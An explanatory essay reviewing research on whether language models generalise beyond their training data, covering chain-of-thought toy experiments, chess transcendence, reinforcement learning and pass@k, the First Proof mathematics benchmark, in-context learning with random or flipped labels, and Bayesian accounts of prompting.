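Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can establish exactly how unfamiliar a problem is to it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* avoids this by training toy transformers on letter puzzles with two operations, one that replaces each letter and one that moves the first letter to the end. The training data included three of the four possible sequences of two operations: replace twice, replace then move, and move then replace. The models were 100% correct on these. They also wrote the intermediate step correctly every time on the fourth sequence, move twice, but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time.

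When models trained only on "replace then move" were tested on "move then replace", all their answers were right but all their intermediate steps were wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so a model could use the familiar order and still reach the correct answer. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to make four.

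The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, and supports this with a mathematical bound:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions.

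The bound does not predict the failures. If the test uses a sequence of operations that never occurred in training, the training and test distributions share no problems and $\Delta$ is 1. The right-hand side is then at least $2B$, twice the worst loss any model could have, so a model would satisfy the bound whether it solved every new puzzle or none.

The experiments are more informative, but they support a narrower conclusion. The training data contained only three sequences, and a model could fit them equally well by learning a different procedure for each one as by treating the two operations as separate parts. Fine-tuning also quickly repaired the failure, even when only about 15 in every 100,000 examples were the missing kind of puzzle. These examples were too few to cover the possible strings, so the models must have generalised from them.

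The paper reports similar trends in two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, after they were fine-tuned on the puzzles, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to toy models. These results don't show how the two models would handle a new combination without the fine-tuning, which may have taught them to treat each sequence as a separate task.

Another of the paper's hypotheses is that success depends on the difference between training and test data, rather than on the model's architecture or size. Experiments by Yang and colleagues are evidence against the claim about architecture. They trained one model on complete worked solutions, and another on the same solutions with everything outside the current subproblem hidden. With enough data, both were accurate on solutions like those in training. On solutions only modestly longer, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while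 the second remained accurate. Since both models trained on the same solutions, the difference must come from how much of the text each could see.

### Can the average of many players beat every one of them?

If a model returns the average of the internet, it seems to follow that it can be no better than the people who wrote its training text. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess, because ratings make skill easy to measure. The researchers trained 50-million-parameter transformers on game records from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated below a ceiling of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models received the moves and results as text, but no board, rules or player ratings.

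The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500, higher than any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement depends on the temperature. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest split equally among six bad ones. A well-trained model gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each bad one 0.1. At a temperature of 1 it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Low temperature works like a vote in which the most popular move wins, so mistakes that differ from player to player lose.

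Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the change in temperature is necessary. If $k$ players $f_1, \dots, f_k$ contribute equally to every position, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 plays like their mixture $\bar{f}$. Its expected success $R$ is the average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its parts:

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

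In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the gain was large, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders.

Voting doesn't help when people make the same mistake. If half the players fall into a trap and 40% find the right move, a model at low temperature falls into the trap every time, so it does worse than the players. Zhang and colleagues offer a related explanation for why the model failed to improve on its players. Random errors may account for the gap between players rated 1,000 and 1,500, but they don't account for the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. In support of this, the recorded moves became less varied as the rating ceiling rose. But the explanation rests on only three models, and the researchers could measure variety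 only in common positions, most of them near the start or end of a game.

The result is compatible with the strict version of the folk theory, in which a model returns the most common view, but it refutes the inference that such a model cannot be better than its sources. The most common answer may beat nearly everyone's if people's errors on a question are independent, but a low temperature makes the model more consistently wrong on questions that most people get wrong for the same reason.

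A simple count of votes cannot be the whole mechanism, though. After about 15 moves, most chess positions have occurred only once in the data, so there are no votes to count and the model has to use what it learned from other positions. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that the model removes errors, but are not evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

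Lowering the temperature makes a model favour answers that were already likely, whether or not they are right, but reinforcement learning can make it favour the right ones. For mathematics and code, developers have the model attempt a problem many times, check the attempts with a program, and train the model to make the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

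*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the second answer. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning by a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts. The study also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning the trained models used, and it concludes that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

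A hypothetical example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose that after reinforcement learning a model always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, so it scores 60% with any number of attempts. If the base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it scores about 5% with one attempt, 64% with 20 and 99.4% with 100. Reinforcement learning has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but has removed its small chance of solving the other 40 problems.

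But a high score after many attempts isn't always a sign of ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts. This objection is weaker for programming, where a random program will hardly ever pass a thorough set of tests.

The two sides may also mean different things by "ability". A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so in a sense a base model can already produce any proof. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of a complete solution is about 1 in $10^{30}$, and no practical number of attempts would produce one. If training raises the chance at each step to 99%, the model solves the problem more than a third of the time. Someone could call this greater reliability, but in practice the model can now solve a problem that it could not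 solve before.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base when the training follows a curriculum, in which problems typically become harder over time. The order plausibly matters because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes only 16, it will almost certainly earn no reward and learn nothing from the problem. Practice on easier problems could raise its success rate enough for it to learn from the harder one. A limit observed under one training procedure therefore need not apply to others.

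The 2025 study also found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's outputs, can introduce new patterns of reasoning, which offers another way past the limit. The disagreement is therefore about what a model can learn from its own attempts, not whether further training of a base model can ever add an ability.

### Research mathematics

A new theorem is a harder test than an altered school problem, because its proof should appear nowhere in the training text. Mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI systems on such problems. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They knew the answers but had not made them public until they posted their solutions on 13 February 2026. The first batch was an informal experiment. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers let people work on the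 problems for a week, set no rules and graded nothing. Claimed successes on these questions therefore have no official verdict.

The second batch was a formal benchmark, which the organisers created, tested and graded between March and June 2026. They appointed expert referees to judge the proofs. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the referees accepted its answers to six of the ten problems as correct, with at most minor revisions, and that a seventh answer made partial progress but needed major revisions.

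ProofCouncil is a system that calls language models many times for each problem, at a cost of about \$350. Another entry in the challenge, a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, cost about \$12. ProofCouncil's developers left one of the ten problems out of their comparison as uninformative. Of the other nine, ProofCouncil solved six and the single query solved four. The two-problem difference is too small to show precisely how much the extra work helps. The single query's four solutions are better evidence of what a model can do on its own, although a commercial product may also do additional work behind a single query.

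Systems of this kind differ in how much they add to the model. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes Aletheia, which repeatedly writes, checks and revises a solution in ordinary mathematical prose. Aristotle combines informal reasoning with a search for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, and has a separate program for geometry. If a model suggests 1,000 proofs and Lean rejects 999, the system has produced a correct proof even though the model was nearly always wrong, so the achievement belongs to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

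Human judgement also plays a part, often before the model starts, when people choose questions they consider interesting or within reach, and after it finishes, when experts find and correct errors. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* describes a system called Iteris, whose results on open problems in computational mathematics were reviewed and corrected by experts. ProofCouncil also worked on a problem submitted by one of its own developers. Three outside experts judged the result new and the argument probably correct, and have since verified most of the proof together with that developer. Their involvement makes the result more credible than the developers' word alone, but it is a different kind of evidence from a review by referees appointed by someone other than the developers.

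Selective reporting can make models look more capable than they are, even when every proof is correct. If people try systems on 1,000 open problems and announce only the ten successes, the public doesn't learn that the success rate was 1%. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have made in their papers. A random sample includes the dull and hopeless problems that announcements would leave out, so the share solved is a fairer estimate of how well a model handles a typical conjecture.

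The graded First Proof results refute the strict lookup theory, which predicts that a model will fail whenever its training text doesn't contain the answer. The organisers chose statements whose proofs had not appeared on the internet or in print. An equivalent result might exist somewhere under another name, but this is unlikely to explain all of the accepted proofs. The results don't rule out looser versions of the theory, because a new proof can consist entirely of known lemmas and standard techniques in a new order, as many proofs by human mathematicians do.

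The proofs also don't show how the model found them. A network could arrive at the right argument through a general grasp of the subject, through many partial rules like those that pretrained models use for arithmetic, or through many poor attempts and a good filter. The referees would see the same proof in each case. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to examine the discarded attempts and intervene in the network while it works, or retrain the model without particular papers. Outsiders can do none of this with a commercial model such as GPT-5.5 Pro.

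## Do examples in a prompt teach a model a task or only identify it?

GPT-4 solved far more of Wu and colleagues' base-9 sums when its prompt included 16 worked examples. The examples may have taught it to carry in base 9. It may instead have already learned the method from the small amount of base-9 arithmetic on the web, in which case the examples only kept it from adding in base 10.

Researchers disagree in the same way about in-context learning in general. Some think a model learns a new mapping from inputs to outputs when it processes the examples. Others think it learned its tasks in pretraining, and the examples only identify which one the prompt calls for. If the second view is right, even a hundred examples won't help with a task that pretraining did not cover.

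### Three versions of one prompt

Correct examples should help whether they teach the model a task or only identify it, so the informative experiments change the labels. Suppose a prompt gives four labelled film reviews and then an unlabelled fifth, "Warm and beautifully acted".

| Review in the prompt | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | negative | negative |
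| "I wanted my money back" | negative | negative | positive |
| "Sharp, funny and moving" | positive | positive | negative |
| "The plot goes nowhere" | negative | positive | positive |
| **Predicted label for the fifth review if examples only identify the task** | positive | positive | positive |
| **Predicted label if the model learns the mapping** | positive | no better than a guess | negative |

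If examples only identify the task, the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to show that it is about sentiment, and it makes no difference which label follows which review. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, write this condition as

$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}),$$

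where $x_i$ are the example inputs and $y_i$ their labels. On the left the model receives them as pairs, and on the right it receives the same inputs and labels unpaired. Pan and colleagues call the ability that satisfies this equation task recognition. Task learning is the ability to pick up a new mapping from the pairs.

### Random labels cost little

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. They used every model with both a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

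Replacing the correct labels with random ones reduced performance by between 0 and 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, the examples still provided at least 92% of their usual benefit in three of the four reported settings, although GPT-J's performance in classification dropped by nearly 10 points.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Listing the inputs without labels, or the labels without inputs, produced scores about as low as giving no examples, or lower. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels to choose from and how to lay out an answer.

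Example texts may also help, even with the wrong labels, because they lead the model to recall memorised training data. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that examples often have this effect, and that most of it comes from the inputs without their labels. When examples improved performance, the improvement correlated strongly with the amount of memorised data recalled. The correlation doesn't show that recall caused the improvement, but it is a reason for caution about public datasets, which a model may have read in training.

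Min and colleagues say their findings suggest that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels. They accept that models learn in a broader sense, since the models adapt to the labels and format. People who repeat the finding as "labels don't matter" usually leave out how much the results vary around the averages. On Financial Phrasebank, a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. With the direct method, several of the smaller models did little better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly make them worse.

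### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are a more demanding test than random ones because they follow a consistent rule that contradicts the familiar one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested flipped labels on five families of models from OpenAI and Google, usually with 16 examples of each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that had learned the flipped rule would score below chance.

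OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so it followed the flipped labels on most questions but not all. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The smaller models barely changed their answers. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%, so flipped labels removed its usual preference for the correct answer but did not reverse it. That was the largest model in Min and colleagues' study, so they had tested no model that follows flipped labels.

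Post-training, as well as size, affects how a model uses examples. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on instructions, never fell clearly below chance with flipped labels, though it learned new labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than ordinary PaLM did. Wei and colleagues infer that this fine-tuning strengthens both the ability to learn new labels and the reliance on familiar meanings, but strengthens the reliance more. Some instruction-tuned models still follow flipped labels. text-davinci-002 did, and it belongs to a family that OpenAI had also tuned on instructions.

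Pan and colleagues used meaningless labels to separate task learning from task recognition. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets with correct labels, with random labels, and with no instructions and the labels replaced by numbers, letters or symbols. In the last condition, a model cannot tell from the label "1" whether it stands for praise or criticism, so it has to use the pairs of inputs and labels in the prompt. The researchers found that pretrained models tend to associate even "0" with "negative", so they reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt.

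Even models with 350 million parameters performed better than chance with random labels, but their performance stayed roughly flat with larger models and more examples. Performance with meaningless labels started lower and improved with model size and the number of examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones. The gains were smaller for natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, than for sentiment.

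GPT-3 could learn that "1" means praise, but did not learn to call praise "negative". These results are compatible because a model starts with a much stronger preference about what "negative" means than about what "1" means. These abilities also depend on more than model size. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, report that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining. Wen and colleagues found that even large models switch between following flipped labels and ignoring them from one checkpoint to the next.

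### How far examples can override pretraining

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label test but measured the log-probability of the correct label, which is more sensitive than accuracy. For example, if a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 after correct examples and 0.60 after random ones, its answer and accuracy stay the same even though the labels have affected it. They tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with every number of examples from none to as many as would fit.

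When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made it significantly worse. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got worse on all nine datasets. On the SST-2 film reviews, the average log-probability it gave the correct label fell by 0.51. If the logarithms are natural, this multiplies the typical probability by $e^{-0.51}$, or about 0.6. On another dataset, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the fall was only 0.04.

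These results explain much of the earlier finding. Kossen and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues measured only the final choice of answer, that random labels have a larger effect when a prompt has more than the 16 examples used in that study, and that random labels affect larger models more. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that, with a few examples of a familiar task, wrong labels often leave a small model's answers unchanged.

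Kossen and colleagues also devised a task that no model could have seen in training: identifying who had written each message in a private exchange between two of the researchers. Every model except one small version of Falcon did better than chance. A model may have learned in pretraining how people's writing styles differ, but it must have learned which of these two people writes in which style from the labelled examples in the prompt.

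Niu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with artificial patterns. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, they tested Pythia models on patterns of randomly chosen tokens, and every model with more than 400 million parameters was almost perfect on one such task. The models could not have memorised those sequences, but they could have learned in pretraining to continue whatever pattern a text contains, and the examples may only have triggered that general skill. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

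Examples did not fully overcome the preferences that models acquired in pretraining. When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels, the models' accuracy at predicting the flipped labels rose above chance, but the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap stopped closing as examples were added. Telling the models explicitly that the labels were flipped helped at first and then made no further difference. The models learned meaningless labels faster than flipped ones but more slowly than ordinary ones.

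Kossen and colleagues say that this contradicts Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override what they learned in pretraining. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wei and colleagues count which label the model chooses, while Kossen and colleagues also measure how certain it is. A model can choose the flipped label most of the time and still be unsure. Greater size does not reliably remove this uncertainty, which is measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 for complete certainty and 0.69 for an even choice between two labels. On SST-2, the entropy gap between flipped and ordinary labels shrank from 0.52 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.17 for the largest, but on AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, it grew from 0.75 to 1.00.

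The order of the examples matters too. Some prompts gave ordinary labels first and then an equal number of flipped ones, and others reversed the order. A learner that weighed all the examples equally would make the same predictions either way, but the models favoured whichever rule came last. This shows a difference from standard learning methods rather than a failure to learn, because giving more weight to recent examples is sensible if the task might have changed.

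### Formal tasks and many examples

Models can rely heavily on prior knowledge when assigning sentiment and topic labels, so de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used tasks with exact rules. One task is to decide whether a string such as 10100 contains an even number of zeros, and another is to find a route through a maze. According to TechTalks' *Is LLM in-context learning real learning?* (2025), the study collected more than 1.8 million predictions from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine such tasks.

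Accuracy kept improving with more examples and often peaked at 50 to 100. Min and colleagues had seen little improvement beyond eight examples, and suggested that additional ones mainly help a learner work out which label goes with which input. If so, the continued improvement is a sign that the models were using how inputs and labels were paired.

De Wynter also replaced the instructions with nonsense such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" and left the examples intact. With enough examples, the models did almost as well as with clear instructions. Min and colleagues had kept meaningful words but broken the pairing of inputs with labels, which also did little harm. Apparently a model needs only one source of information about a familiar task, and the examples can supply it when the instructions don't. The models may not have learned the rule from scratch, because counting zeros in a string is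 a common programming exercise that the examples might only have identified.

The models' accuracy fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples. The drop was largest when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, which was otherwise often the best method. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, peak accuracy on closely related tasks could differ by 31%, and simple methods such as decision trees beat the language models' average on about half the tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but has a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. That is a fair conclusion for these four models, which are all old by now and were not trained to reason at length before answering.

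### Forming a structure and using it

A prompt can also define a structure that the model has to work out before it can do the task. For *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on lines and grids like this one:

```
lamp    river   coin    shoe
tiger   bread   cloud   knife
piano   salt    glove   train
egg     moon    chair   leaf
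```

The model never receives the grid itself. It receives a long walk across it, such as "lamp, tiger, bread, river, coin", in which each word is next to the one before. The researchers then look at the model's representations, the lists of numbers with which it encodes each word internally. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ represent two words at grid positions $G_i$ and $G_j$, they calculate the correlation across all pairs of words between

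$$\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert G_i - G_j \rVert_1.$$

In three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, the distance between two words' representations generally became more correlated with the number of steps between the words on the grid as the walk got longer. The models' internal arrangement of the words therefore came to resemble the grid.

The models sometimes had trouble using that arrangement. When the walk was at the start of the model's own reply and the model only had to continue it, the model reliably produced a neighbour of the last word. When the same walk was in the user's message, with an instruction to predict the next word, the models often failed, although their representations resembled the grid just as closely.

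A second task asked the models to infer a rule rather than just name a neighbour. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of the rule, such as lamp → piano, river → salt and coin → glove, and then a new word, "tiger". The rule was to move two rows down, so the answer was "egg". The four open models did badly on most versions. On a four-by-four grid they reached about 40% for rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, picking any word that had appeared next to the given one would score 33%, so 40% is little evidence that they had worked out the rule.

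The models did much better when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Longer walks and solved examples of the whole exercise did not help much. Lepori and colleagues also found that a word's representation matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk. They call the representations largely "inert", meaning that the information is in the network but does not influence the answer.

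The comparison with coordinates may overstate the difficulty of using a representation, because coordinates distinguish "down" from "across" and the walk does not. The walk shows only which words are neighbours, so the model also has to infer the direction from the examples. Predicting the next word requires only a record of which words have appeared side by side, not their direction or layout.

The same caution applies to *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, where Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 on walks through a six-by-six grid of words. After a long walk, the model strongly favoured neighbouring words as the next word, and it did about as well on new five-word routes as on routes it had already seen in the prompt. This rules out copying whole routes, but the model could still have relied on a record of which pairs of words had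 appeared together. As the walk grew longer and the predictions improved, the path that the model's representations traced from word to word became straighter. Question-and-answer prompts produced no consistent straightening, which suggests that the model processes the two kinds of prompt differently. If so, it might not readily use a structure formed during the walk once the examples of the rule begin.

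Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5), which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They did much better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Given explicit coordinates, both Gemini models were almost perfect. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually but not always mentioned a grid of the right size, and a description counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. The researchers conclude that these models fail mainly at forming or using the structure, but they cannot say which because they could not inspect the models' internal representations. Gemini Pro did worse without written reasoning, while Flash sometimes did better. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may be able to handle the grids.

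### Which reading fits which models

The pairing of inputs and labels affects even Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which gave correct answers a lower probability when the labels were random. Examples therefore do more than identify the task. Still, the view that they only identify it is a reasonable approximation for the answers that small models give on familiar tasks. It is closest to the truth for MetaICL, a small model trained specifically to use examples, whose score fell by less than one point with random labels.

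The strict learning view, that a model will adopt any mapping given enough examples, fails for Flan-PaLM and for the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models. A weaker version holds for large models such as PaLM, text-davinci-002 and the biggest Llama 2, which can learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of input. They learn this most easily when pretraining has given them no contrary preference.

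Someone who thinks examples only identify a task can accept all of this. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the new labels back to concepts it already has. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", for example, only the names are new. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, learning from a prompt mostly means identifying the right one. Tong's *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) presents a theory in which examples and instructions can also retrieve tasks that combine simpler ones, so a model could do a new task by identifying and assembling familiar parts.

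This looser identification reading is hard to refute, since almost any task has familiar parts, but it implies that models should do worse as more of the task is new. The experiments fit that pattern. Large models readily attach new names to praise and criticism, identify the writers of private messages better than chance, and mostly fail when the prompt also has to supply the grid on which a rule operates. But these tasks differ in both difficulty and novelty, so a fair test would have to vary how much of a task is new without changing how hard it is.

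## Is learning from a prompt Bayesian inference?

The examples in a prompt often fit more than one task. The line "Kenya → Nairobi" could come from a list of capitals or a list of largest cities, so a model continuing the list should allow for both. Bayesian inference gives an exact rule for weighing such possibilities, and many researchers have proposed that in-context learning at least approximates it. If they are right, models don't need separate training to learn from examples, because the ability comes with predicting text well.

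### Weighing the possible tasks

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), the first to make this proposal were Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that a hidden concept shapes each pretraining document. A biographical article, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model can predict the next words better if it works out that it is reading a biography. When a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads to "Polish". If each concept counts as a task, the best possible prediction is

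$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{tasks}}p(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of a task once the prompt is known. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to

$$p(\text{prompt}\mid\text{task})\;p(\text{task}),$$

where $p(\text{task})$ is the prior, here the task's share of the pretraining text.

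Suppose lists of capitals are four times as common as lists of largest cities, so the priors are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that when a country's capital and largest city differ, a list gives the wrong one 5% of the time. Brazil's capital is Brasília and its largest city is São Paulo. The table shows what the formula then predicts for "Brazil →".

| Examples before "Brazil →" | Probability that the task is largest cities | Probability of "São Paulo" |
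|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Kenya → Nairobi | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| The same, then Australia → Sydney | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| The same, then Turkey → Istanbul | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Nairobi is both the capital and the largest city of Kenya, so the first example doesn't change the odds. "Sydney" is 19 times as likely in a list of largest cities as in a list of capitals, so the second example moves the odds from 4 to 1 against the largest-cities task to nearly 5 to 1 in favour of it.

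Since the training loss is lowest at the true probabilities, training pushes a model towards this formula if the text comes from a mixture of tasks. Not knowing the task adds little to the ideal predictor's loss. With $N$ equally common tasks, it gives any text at least $1/N$ of the probability that a predictor that knew the task would give it, so its total loss is at most $\log_2 N$ bits higher. For 1,000 tasks that is about 10 bits, or 0.1 bits per token in a prompt of 100 tokens. The survey describes a later result of the same form, which bounds the error by $\log(N)/\tau$ for a context of length $\tau$.

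Real prompts complicate the argument because they don't look like pretraining documents. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues therefore had to prove that a predictor fitted to ordinary documents can still find the right task, $\theta^*$, in a prompt made of separate examples. It can if, for every rival task $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

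KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. The left side adds up the evidence against the rival over the $k$ tokens of an example, and the right side is the error from the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples help because they provide more evidence per join. The proof also assumes that the model fits the pretraining text perfectly and that the task in the prompt is one of the tasks behind that text.

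To test these ideas, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each document came from one of five concepts, each a set of probabilities for moving between hidden states that produced the tokens. The researchers trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. Extra examples didn't help when the training data contained only one concept or random transitions between tokens. They also didn't help when the prompts came from five new concepts, as the theory would predict.

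The theory does not explain some other results. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the largest transformer reached 84.7% accuracy and an LSTM about a quarter of its size reached 95.8%, although the ideal predictor is the same for both. Rearranging the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, far more than reordering independent examples should.

### The ideal, the behaviour and the mechanism

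The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian can mean that the ideal predictor is Bayesian. This follows mathematically from the assumption that text comes from a mixture of tasks, so no experiment on a network can refute it. The assumption may still describe real text poorly.

It can also mean that a model's answers are close to those of a Bayesian predictor. This is a claim about behaviour, and researchers can test it by comparing the model's probabilities with an exact calculation. They have to specify the tasks and the prior first, because otherwise the claim is true in some sense of every language model. Multiplying any model's next-token probabilities along a text gives a probability for the whole text, and conditioning these whole-text probabilities on the earlier tokens gives back the model's predictions.

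The strongest version of the claim is that the network itself carries out Bayesian updating, for instance by keeping a probability for each possible task and revising it with every example. Good answers can't establish this, because a network could produce the Bayesian answer for coin flips by counting heads and applying a fixed formula, or by another procedure, such as the gradient descent that some researchers think attention layers perform. Researchers have to intervene in the network to find out which procedure it uses.

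### The martingale test

Suppose a coin has landed heads twice and tails once. If every bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, here 3/5 or 0.6. Now let the predictor make up the next flip itself, according to its own probabilities. With probability 0.6 it adds heads and its estimate rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it adds tails and its estimate falls to 3/6. On average the new estimate is

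$$0.6\times\tfrac{4}{6}+0.4\times\tfrac{3}{6}=0.6,$$

the same as before. A sequence with this property is a martingale. An invented flip contains no information about the coin, so it should not change the estimate on average. If a model instead moved to 0.8 after inventing heads and 0.5 after inventing tails, its average estimate would rise to 0.68 without any new evidence.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They point out that the test has a practical use. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial, and has a model generate the other 50 results to decide whether to stop early. If the model fails the test, the decision may depend on how many results it generates, or in what order.

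In the coin experiment, the models received 50 flips and continued the sequence. When they added 25 flips, most results were within the range a Bayesian predictor would produce, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, more models drifted outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin flips, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian prediction under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

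Falck and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the rate expected of Bayesian inference as flips accumulated. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the expected rate. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The failures on long continuations are the weakest evidence for this. If a model has a 1% chance of going off task at each flip, it will do so in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues make this point, so they rely mainly on short continuations. Failures on those, such as GPT-4's, are harder to explain this way.

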